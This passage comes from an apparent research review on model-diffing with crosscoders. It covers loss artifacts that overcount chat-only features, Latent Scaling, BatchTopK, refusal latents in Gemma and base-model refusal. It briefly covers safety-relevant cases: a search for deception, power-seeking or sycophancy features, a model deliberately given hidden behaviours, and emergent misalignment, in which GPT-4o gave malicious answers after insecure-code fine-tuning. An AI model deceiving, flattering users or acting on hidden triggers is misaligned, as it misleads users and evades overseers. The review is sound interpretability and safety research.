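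Lindsey and colleagues published this work as a preliminary note and asked readers to treat it like results from a lab meeting. They say they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret. The four to five thousand chat-only latents therefore don't amount to that many new concepts, and they didn't test whether the base model lacks them.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, by the group that ran the first transfer tests, soon repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Its crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from real user conversations. The same three clusters appeared, and most shared directions were again closely aligned. But there were about 225 chat-only latents and only about 60 base-only ones, whereas the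 two numbers had been nearly equal for Claude.

In the post's modest examples, a base-only latent seems to be active when the assistant starts to respond, and a chat-only latent at the end of an instruction, just before the response. The post suggests that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace outdated representations of the dialogue. A comment on the post suggests that a base-only latent could instead represent a feature that chat training made active all the time. The crosscoder could absorb that feature into the chat decoder's constant vector, and a latent would then be needed only for the base model.

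### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues found two ways the crosscoder's loss can make a feature look new when the base model also has it. They call the simpler one Complete Shrinkage. If a direction is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base decoder to zero, leaving the direction in the base model's reconstruction error.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that whenever a latent is active its activation is 1, and that at those tokens the chat model contains a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 at strength 1, while the base model contains it at strength 0.5. Set the penalty $\lambda$ to 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be the lengths of the latent's chat and base decoder directions, both along $\mathbf{u}$. The latent's share of the loss is then

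$$(1-p)^2 + p + (0.5-q)^2 + q$$

The chat part is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where its derivative, $-2(1-p)+1$, is zero. The derivative of the base part is $-2(0.5-q)+1 = 2q$, which is positive for every $q$ above zero, so the base part is lowest at $q = 0$. The decoder norms are therefore 0.5 for chat and 0 for base. This makes the relative norm 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model has the direction at half strength.

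In this example, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each strength and stops at zero. This distorts the comparison even when the base model's direction isn't reduced to zero. If the strength in the base model were 0.6, the norms would be 0.5 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the relative norm would be 0.9, which is still chat-only. To count as shared, the direction would need a strength of at least 0.9 in the base model. A real crosscoder usually subtracts a smaller fraction of a feature's strength, and the fraction varies from latent to latent. But the error always makes a feature that chat training strengthened look more like a new one.

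### Latent Decoupling

The other problem, which Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling, arises because a crosscoder latent has a single activation for both models, so it can't be active in one and inactive in the other. For example, both models might represent the sycophantic praise feature with the same direction but activate it on different text. Courtiers' speeches could activate it in both models, a user's request for feedback only in the chat model, and certain film reviews only in the base model.

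An informative dictionary would have three latents for this feature: a shared one for the courtiers, a chat-only one for the feedback requests and a base-only one for the reviews. But a crosscoder can reconstruct both models equally well with two. A chat-only latent covers the courtiers and the feedback requests, and a base-only latent covers the courtiers and the reviews. On the courtiers' speeches, the single shared latent would have cost

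$$\lambda f \left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The penalties on the two separate latents are $\lambda f \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|$ and $\lambda f \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|$, which add up to the same amount. The loss therefore does not favor the informative solution, and the other solution leaves a latent free for something else. The resulting chat-only latent looks like a new praise feature, even though the base model uses the same direction on the same speeches.

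Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's direction in the chat model had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only latent's direction in the base model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never active together. In the remaining 40% or so, they were often active together, as Latent Decoupling predicts. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, so exact twins can explain only a small part of the overcounting. The base model's version of a feature may also be spread over several other latents, which a search for pairs would miss.

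The pairs that never overlap, however, look like an old direction that became active in new contexts after chat training, and even the informative three-latent solution would give those contexts a chat-only latent. The label "chat-only" can therefore be correct about when a latent is active and still mislead readers about where its direction came from. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned direction from an existing one whose activation pattern has changed.

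### Latent Scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents are false, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder and ask how well the latent's *chat* direction explains the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that comes closest to the base activations over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_t \left\|\beta f_i(t)\, \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}(t)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\; \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}(t)}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_t f_i(t)^2}$$

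They compute $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio:

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

The ratio is near 0 if the direction is absent from the base model at the tokens where the latent is active, and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. In the example of Complete Shrinkage, the chat decoder direction has length 0.5. The base activation is $0.5\,\mathbf{u}$, so the best multiple is 1, and the chat activation is $\mathbf{u}$, so the best multiple is 2. The ratio is therefore 0.5, which correctly shows that the base model has the direction at half strength. The penalty also shortened the chat decoder, but this cancels in the ratio.

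However, a ratio of 0.5 could mean that chat training strengthened a direction, used it in new contexts or rotated it. The formula multiplies the direction's strength by how often it is present when the latent is active, so the base model might have the direction at half strength every time or at full strength half the time. It might also have a different direction at full strength every time, at 60 degrees to the chat model's, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Even a wholly new direction can have a ratio above zero, because superposition makes it overlap a little with others.

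Minder and colleagues separate the two kinds of false latent by applying the same formula to parts of the activation. The error ratio uses the part that the crosscoder's other latents leave unexplained, and it is high after Complete Shrinkage (0.5 in the example). The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation, and it is high after Latent Decoupling because another latent adds the direction to the base model's reconstruction. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

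The crosscoder has 73,728 latents, covers the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of user conversations. By relative norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. Of the chat-only latents, 2,132, or 67%, had a ratio above 0.6 and so counted as false. Requiring both ratios to be below 0.6 left 982 latents, while a limit of 0.4 left 201 and a limit of 0.2 left 13. Most chat-only latents fail at each of these limits, but the number that pass depends so much on the limit that no single figure is a natural count of what chat training added to Gemma.

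Most of the failures aren't ordinary shared latents with the wrong label, either. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, compared the reconstruction ratios of chat-only and shared latents. Only 18% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of the shared latents. Roughly half of all chat-only latents therefore lie in between. They are too present in the base model to count as new, but less present than a typical shared latent. These could be features that chat training strengthened, rotated or put to wider use, but the ratio doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

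The same test gave similar results for other models. In the table, "later model" means the chat model, except in the last two rows, where it means a chat or reasoning model that developers trained further on a narrow domain.

| Models compared | Latents that seem specific to the later model | False (ratio above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% |
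| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning model before and after more RL | 59 | 98.3% |

The share of false latents is highest where the later training seems to have changed the model least. That makes sense if the loss produces some false latents regardless of the training, because they would make up most of the total when little has really changed. The crosscoder is therefore least reliable for small changes, such as one new disposition in an otherwise familiar model.

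The number of chat-only latents also depends heavily on the crosscoder's setup. For the same layer of the same two models, and with the same cutoffs, Minder and colleagues' crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only latents, while the smaller replication crosscoder has 265. The replication has fewer latents in total, and its training conversations lacked Gemma's markers for user and assistant turns, on which many chat-only latents are active. Minder and colleagues also ran their test on the replication and found the same problems, with more Complete Shrinkage than in their own crosscoder.

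### Does the test pick out the latents that matter?

Minder and Dumas tested whether the latents that look most specific to the chat model account for more of its behaviour. On 512 conversations, they fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's normal ones. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Over the second to tenth tokens of the answers, it was 1.047. They then replaced the base model's version of selected latents with the chat model's version, which should bring the predictions closer to normal.

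Relative norm did not identify the chat-only latents that helped most. The half with the highest values lowered the divergence to 0.740, while the half with the lowest values lowered it to 0.619. Over whole answers, the two halves were practically tied. When Minder and Dumas ranked the latents by Latent Scaling instead, the more chat-specific half helped more. Minder and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents and tested how well the descriptions predicted when each latent was active. The descriptions were least accurate for the chat-only latents with the worst ratios. Some of the uninterpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet may be false ones for the same reason, but neither of the two Anthropic notes applies a test like Latent Scaling to Claude.

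A latent's effect on behaviour doesn't by itself show where the latent came from. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a version of the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning and counts it as successful on a fine-tuned model if it finds at least one latent with a confirmed effect on behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten models tested. This helps someone looking for the cause of a behaviour, but the latents could still date from pretraining, since steering with a pretraining direction can change behaviour too.

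Minder and colleagues trace both kinds of false latent to the penalty on decoder norms. A crosscoder that instead limits how many latents can be active produces far fewer false latents.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were also polysemantic, meaning they were active in several seemingly unrelated contexts. It would be odd if chat training mainly added features like these, so they suspected that the crosscoder was causing the pattern and built a toy model to test this.

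The toy model generates artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the crosscoder's exclusive latents were active no more often than its shared ones. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became active much more often, as in the real models. The effect therefore appears when latents are scarce, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even Anthropic's largest SAEs have far too few latents for everything a real model represents.

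Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models and incurs the penalty in both. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model where it has a direction. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 4, and an exclusive one by 2. If there isn't room for everything, an exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often to be worth including, which it can do by combining several unrelated features. The argument seems right, but it predicts a factor of about two for otherwise similar latents. The factor in the real models is about ten, so something else probably contributes.

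Like an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder would probably have no separate latent for a very rare new feature, such as one for deceiving the user. The feature might instead be mixed into a dense latent whose label doesn't mention it. A crosscoder can therefore have too many chat-only latents overall and still miss the new feature that a safety researcher cares about.

The proposed fix is to reserve part of the dictionary for what the two models have in common. Of roughly 250,000 latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000, forced each of these to have the same decoder direction in both models, and gave them a much lower penalty. With $S$ for the reserved latents and $F$ for the rest, the penalty becomes

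$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where $\lambda_S$ is between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda_F$. The reserved latents can be active often at little cost, so they take over much of the common activity that would otherwise compete for space. The exclusive latents then became about as sparse as the shared ones and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned only for helpfulness, most of them were about tool use and chatbot behaviour. In another comparison, with a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden behaviour, most of them matched that behaviour.

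An interpretable latent can still be wrongly counted as new. For example, a latent for tool use might be easy to understand but also be present in the base model at half strength. The fix keeps the sum of decoder norms for all the ordinary latents, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling can still occur among them.

The fix also left the two models with nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. The toy model can't explain this, because its numbers followed the true proportions. Both crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B have more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, so equality isn't a general property of crosscoders either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed the chat transcripts from the training data, in case these had produced chatbot latents in both models. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two models' numbers stayed equal.

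Their remaining hypothesis is that chat training slightly changes when existing features are active. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the chat model's version might also depend on what the user asked. When they gave the toy model features that were only sometimes active in both models at once, the crosscoder split the least synchronized ones into a separate latent for each model, so both models had the same number of exclusive latents. This closely resembles Latent Decoupling. If it also happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of the four to five thousand chat-only latents would be altered versions of features from pretraining, each with a counterpart among the base-only latents. Searching the Claude crosscoder for such pairs, as Minder and colleagues did for Gemma, would test this directly.

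## What chat training adds once the overcounting is corrected

To correct for Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder without the penalty on decoder norms. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the same training text and number of latents. The number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134. Most of the remaining latents are easy to interpret, and several concern refusal. None of those the paper describes concerns deception, power-seeking or sycophancy.

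### Limiting how many latents are active

The new crosscoder uses a rule called BatchTopK. For every latent at every token in a batch of $n$ tokens, training computes

$$v_i = f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

It then keeps the $nk$ largest values in the batch and sets all other activations to zero. Minder and colleagues chose $k = 100$, so a token has 100 active latents on average, though a complicated token can have more. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives dead latents, and neither rewards a short decoder direction.

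In the earlier example of Complete Shrinkage, the chat model had a direction at strength 1 and the base model had it at strength 0.5. Without the penalty, the latent's share of the loss is

$$(1-p)^2 + (0.5-q)^2$$

This is lowest when the chat norm $p$ is 1 and the base norm $q$ is 0.5. The relative norm is then 0.75, which correctly places the latent between shared and chat-only. With the penalty, the relative norm was 1.

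BatchTopK also discourages Latent Decoupling, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latents that the other contexts need. On the courtiers' speeches, a shared praise latent takes up one active slot, whereas separate chat-only and base-only latents take up two.

Latent Scaling confirms the improvement. In the new crosscoder, only 1 of the 134 chat-only latents has a ratio above 0.6, compared with two thirds of the chat-only latents in the old one. The count is 13 of 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 of 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. For the medical and reasoning models, the new crosscoder has no latents that look specific to the later model.

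The figure of 134 still depends on the cutoff of 0.9 for the relative norm, so it should not be read as the number of features that chat training added to Gemma. Even the latent with the highest relative norm, 0.953, has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. About 11,000 other latents lie between the shared range and the two model-specific ranges. Some of these could be features that chat training strengthened, but the chat model's activations are generally larger, which pushes all the relative norms towards the chat side. By Latent Scaling, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the old crosscoder. Removing the penalty therefore revealed true chat-specific latents as well as eliminating false ones.

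The new crosscoder probably still misses some chat-only latents, because it favors shared latents when selecting which ones are active. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which removes this advantage. More chat-only latents appeared, but Latent Decoupling affected them more, so the number that passed both tests did not rise. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the surviving chat-specific latents tend to be active unusually often, so the crosscoder may be missing subtler differences.

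Some of the change from chat training may also be in the shared latents. In the new crosscoder, only 61% of them have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the old one. The rest could be features that chat training rotated, but this is a guess because Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents.

### What the remaining latents respond to

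To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read passages at five levels of activation, formed a hypothesis, and tested it on prompts they wrote themselves. Pairs of similar prompts show how specific some of the latents are:

| The latent responds to | Prompt with a high activation | Similar prompt with a lower activation |
|---|---|---|
| personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
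| false statements by the user | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| questions the model lacks the information to answer | the current gold price (52.4) | what determines the gold price (0) |
| requests for detail | a detailed recipe for apple cake (82.2) | a one-sentence recipe for apple cake (0) |

Other latents respond to jokes, to requests for a summary or a paraphrase, and to requests that leave out necessary information.

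Four latents respond to different reasons for refusing. One has an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb. It is inactive on a remark about disliking French people, a question about why men are evil, and a question about sex. Another is inactive on the bomb question but active on the two prompts that involve stereotypes. A third responds to all four prompts and seems to represent sensitive content in general, and the fourth responds to harmful content in the user's message. A fifth refusal latent becomes active only after the model has refused.

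Steering shows that at least two of these latents can influence what Gemma writes. Minder and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations for the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions at its maximum observed activation, the chat model declined to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. The stereotype latent had to be set to five times its maximum before the answer began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

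These latents are much more about the assistant's situation than the Claude 3 Sonnet latents, which activated on courtiers and film villains. They distinguish what a user wants, whether the model can provide it, and whether it should. Part of the contrast comes from the method, since this crosscoder's training data included conversations and the list includes only latents that look specific to the chat model. But the contrast also fits what chat training rewards. A model pretrained on web text almost certainly has the concepts of a joke and a falsehood already, but chat training may add a direction for "the user has just said something false", which would be useful for deciding how to reply.

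### No latent for deception, power-seeking or sycophancy

The appendix describes 15 latents from the new crosscoder and 5 from the old one. The latent for false statements is the most closely related to sycophancy, because a model has to detect a user's mistake before it can correct it or politely go along with it. The latent's activation alone doesn't show whether Gemma corrects the mistake or goes along with it.

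The absence of the three safety-relevant labels is what one would expect if the features came from pretraining. They would then probably be among the 62,373 shared latents, which the paper leaves mostly unexplored. But the labels could easily be missing even if chat training had created such features:

- Minder and colleagues describe only 15 of the 134 chat-only latents, and they chose ones that were interpretable and interesting.
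- The conversations in the crosscoder's training text contain replies that Gemma didn't write. If Gemma flatters users in its own particular way, the crosscoder would have seen little of it.
- The crosscoder covers layer 13 of 26. When Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, the early mixtures claimed to be ChatGPT. Only after layers 20 to 25 did the model correctly call itself Gemma, so some of what chat training adds seems to depend on later layers.
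- A direction can affect behaviour without having a latent of its own. In Llama 3.1 8B's chat model, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had a direction that produced sycophantic answers when they steered with it. Its highest cosine with any of their crosscoder's 131,072 latents was 0.38.

A model with 2 billion parameters may have little use for a feature that represents deceiving its user over a long task, so the feature's absence there is almost no evidence that a much larger model trained with more RL would lack it. If such a latent were among the 134, it would show that chat training can give Gemma a new deception-related direction or a new use for an existing one.

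### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

Minder and colleagues repeated their causal test with the new crosscoder. They started from the base model's activations, switched selected latents to their chat version, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions.

Replacing all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens (excluding the first token). The old crosscoder did almost exactly as well. The penalty therefore seems to make the labels "chat-only" and "shared" unreliable without reducing how much of the behavioural difference the dictionary captures.

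A test of the labels split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. On the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. Relative norm therefore identifies the important latents in the new crosscoder, which it failed to do in the old one. But at most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the more chat-specific half are chat-only. The test doesn't show how much of the 50% comes from those 134 and how much comes from latents that are also present, more weakly, in the base model.

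Over whole answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error holds at least as much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models as its latents do. Minder and colleagues gave the later layers the base model's reconstruction plus the chat model's error, and this closed slightly more of the gap than replacing all the latents. The percentages closed by the two interventions add up to more than 100 because their effects on the predictions aren't additive. On the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the latents did. The dictionary therefore captures how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues. A disposition that shows up only well into a long answer could lie mostly in the reconstruction error.

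### Activity on the chat markers

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed about half the gap on the first nine tokens, roughly as much as the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Chat training apparently teaches the model to collect information about the request at the markers and to use it when the answer begins.

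Pretraining gives the base model little chance to learn what the chat format's markers mean. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's chat format, so the experimenters had to modify the format slightly. If Gemma 2 2B's base model handles the format as poorly, a latent could look absent from it on the markers even if the same direction is active on an ordinary interview or forum exchange. The label "chat-specific" would then partly reflect the chat format, which would make it weaker evidence about where the latent came from.

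The objection is weaker for latents that are active mostly outside the template tokens. Template tokens account for only 16% of the activity of one false-statement latent and 27% of the activity of the harmful-instructions latent. Even in these cases, the base model is still processing words that follow an unfamiliar marker. A simple control would be to give the base model the same conversations in a plain "User" and "Assistant" format.

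### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A crosscoder spends most of its latents on what the two models have in common. Dumas and colleagues avoided this by training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations at each token:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$$

What the two models share cancels out in the difference SAE, so its whole dictionary can represent what changed. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the behavioural gap, and its error closed only 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. Latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6 closed between 40% and 60% of the gap on their own in the difference SAE, compared with between 10% and 20% in the crosscoder and in an SAE trained on the chat model.

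The difference SAE's advantage doesn't depend on having a large dictionary. It also had many more latents below these limits, which could have explained the advantage, but a much smaller version with 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, 55% with those below 0.6, and 37% with those below 0.3. This makes the method attractive for finding out how chat training changed behaviour.

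The difference between the chat and base models' activations is less helpful for determining when a feature arose. If a direction $\mathbf{u}$ has strength 0.5 in the base model and strength 1 in the chat model, the difference is $0.5\,\mathbf{u}$. The difference is also $0.5\,\mathbf{u}$ if the base model lacks the direction and the chat model has it at strength 0.5. If chat training rotates $\mathbf{u}$ into $\mathbf{w}$, the difference is $\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{u}$, which may resemble neither $\mathbf{u}$ nor $\mathbf{w}$. Distinguishing these cases requires going back to the two models' separate activations, as Latent Scaling does in part.

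Dumas and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to an SAE trained only on the chat model. They found many more chat-specific latents than in the crosscoder, and most were highly interpretable. A change of use is easy to miss with such an SAE, because one praise latent could cover both the courtiers' speeches and the requests for feedback, and the speeches would raise its ratio. But a low ratio is arguably better evidence of a new direction than a chat-only label in a crosscoder, because it means that the base model mostly lacks the direction in all the contexts where the latent is active, at least in the sampled text.

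The reverse experiment, with an SAE from the base model, should have been a good way to find old features in new uses. Dumas and colleagues ran it on the chat model's activations and looked for latents that were much more prominent there than in the base model. They couldn't interpret the ones they found. They suggest five possible reasons:

- The template tokens may have disturbed the activations.
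- The method may need an extra step that keeps only latents with a causal effect on a chosen behaviour.
- The two models may differ too much.
- The SAE may have been too small or not trained for long enough.
- Its training text included conversations, whereas a successful earlier study at OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The failure has so many possible causes that it is poor evidence against reuse. Galichin and colleagues did find base-SAE latents that influence refusal in a chat model, but they knew which behaviour they were looking for and could select latents by comparing harmful with harmless requests.

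### Comparing unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder in a different way, to compare models with different architectures. Before training, their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A therefore has no direction in B, and training does not push it to become shared.

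On artificial data with known features, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. The design is less suitable for counting what a model gained in training, because the experimenter sets the number of exclusive latents in advance. In their main experiments, this was 5% of the dictionary for each model.

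The chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was compared with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B. The latents exclusive to one model in a pair included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in each of the two Qwen-based models, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers accordingly. For instance, strengthening the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

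The comparison cannot show when in training any of these latents arose, because all four models had already been through post-training. Qwen and Llama differ in both their pretraining text and their later training, and either could have produced the party-alignment feature. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same work, states that the method does not determine where a feature came from. Exclusivity also describes only how a model represents something. Llama may have learned the party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

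One would have to compare Qwen3 8B with its own base model instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken made preliminary comparisons between base and fine-tuned models and found "mirror features", pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, that seem to represent the same concept. Reserving latents for each model doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because training can fill the reserved latents with concepts the models share.

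### New features and old ones in new contexts

Mirror features are easy to produce deliberately. The developers of another variant, the tied crosscoder, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on passages that ended just before the word "blue" or "green". They trained one copy to predict the correct colour and swapped the colours in half the passages for the other. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies had a latent exclusive to each, and both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The fine-tuning had changed when the colour directions were active, and the crosscoder represented this change as two features, each belonging to only one model.

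The tied crosscoder is meant to represent such a change directly. Each concept has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model, as before, but three activations instead of one. Leaving out the constant vectors, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

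For the praise feature, the shared activation would cover the courtiers' speeches, the chat activation would cover the requests for feedback, and the base activation would cover the film reviews. The penalty is lower for a shared activation than for separate base and chat activations, so the crosscoder uses separate ones only where the models differ. Comparing how often the chat and shared activations occur gives a rough measure of how new the feature is. A wholly new feature would have a chat activation and almost no shared one.

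A tied crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had no features exclusive to the chat model. Every concept that sometimes activated only in the chat model activated in both models even more often. For one refusal concept, the chat-only activation was highest on an assistant's refusals, and the base-only activation was highest on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. For another, the base-only activation was highest on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training may have combined several kinds of refusal that the base model had learned from different sources.

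This result is consistent with chat training reusing existing features, but the crosscoder's design favours it. The lower the penalty on shared activations, the more training pushes the crosscoder to put different concepts into the same group, and the developers tried only one setting. They expect that a weaker bias toward sharing might reveal some new latents.

Most of the 134 chat-only latents, however, are probably not exact copies of directions that the base model also uses. If one were simply an old direction in a new context, the base model would still use that direction in its old contexts, so the dictionary should contain a shared or base-only latent pointing the same way. Minder and colleagues searched for such partners and found none with a cosine above 0.9, whereas the same kind of search in the old crosscoder had found 109 pairs. The chat-only latents could still be rotated versions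 of old directions or combinations of several, and the search could miss a rare old direction that has no latent of its own.

### Refusal in base models

Refusal is a good test of these interpretations because the crosscoder has clearly labelled chat-specific latents for it, yet base models also refuse harmful requests, about half as often as chat models. *Base LLMs refuse too* gave the models 100 harmful requests and counted answers that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This count may miss some refusals, especially by base models, whose wording is less predictable.

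The base models of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B often refuse in much the same words as a chatbot. Both date from after the release of ChatGPT, so they could have learned this from chatbot answers in their pretraining text. Commenters on the post add that the later Qwen 2 had synthetic data and instructions in its pretraining text, and that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data dates from before November 2022. Its base model also refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

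With LLaMA's own refusal direction added, the base model often produced what the post calls an "incompetent refusal", a claim that it does not understand the request or cannot carry it out. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, again with many incompetent refusals. Training on ordinary text can therefore produce something like refusal, and how often it appears depends heavily on the character the prompt suggests. The fluent, moral refusals of modern chatbots may come from later data.

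The refusal directions also transfer better one way than the other. In the post's experiments, adding the chat model's direction to the base models of Qwen and Gemma reliably made them refuse more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tried the opposite with the same two pairs of models, using harmless requests:

| Chat model | Refusals without steering | With the chat model's direction | With the base model's direction |
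|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |

If chat training had only strengthened an unchanged refusal direction, the base model's version should work nearly as well in the chat model if applied strongly enough. The weak result for Gemma suggests that the chat model's direction contains something the base model's lacks. This could be a new component, or a connection to other features that the base model uses separately. A poor estimate of the base direction would also produce a weak result, particularly if the base model had trouble with the prompt format.

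The role of the separate trigger latents is less clear, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one possibility. It reports that refusal involves several geometrically distinct directions, yet steering with any of them makes the model refuse more often, as if they all acted on the same mechanism. Chat training might therefore have added or sharpened the latents that recognize particular kinds of request, and connected them to a refusal mechanism that already partly existed. This would explain why Gemma has a separate chat-specific latent for stereotypes even though its base model can refuse.

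Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model with these latents, so their results don't show how the base model would respond. If the base model of Gemma 2 2B also refused when given the stereotype direction, its later layers would already be able to turn that direction into a refusal, and chat training would have changed when the direction becomes active. If steering had no recognizable effect on the base model, at any reasonable strength and in a format it can follow, the case that chat training created a new direction would be much stronger.

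## Fine-tuning experiments in which the change is known

Ordinary chat training changes a model in so many ways at once that nobody knows in advance which features a dictionary should find. Researchers can avoid this problem by briefly training a finished model towards one bad behaviour they choose, then comparing its activations before and after. If latents from the base model's dictionary become more active, and adding their directions to the original model produces the same behaviour, the training has probably reused existing features. If the behaviour depends on a direction that the original model lacks, the training has created a new feature.

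OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o give the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour through features it already had. Anthropic's experiments with hidden triggers found latents that seem to belong to the implanted behaviour, but it is less certain that the directions of those latents were new.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow area. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security holes and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the model.

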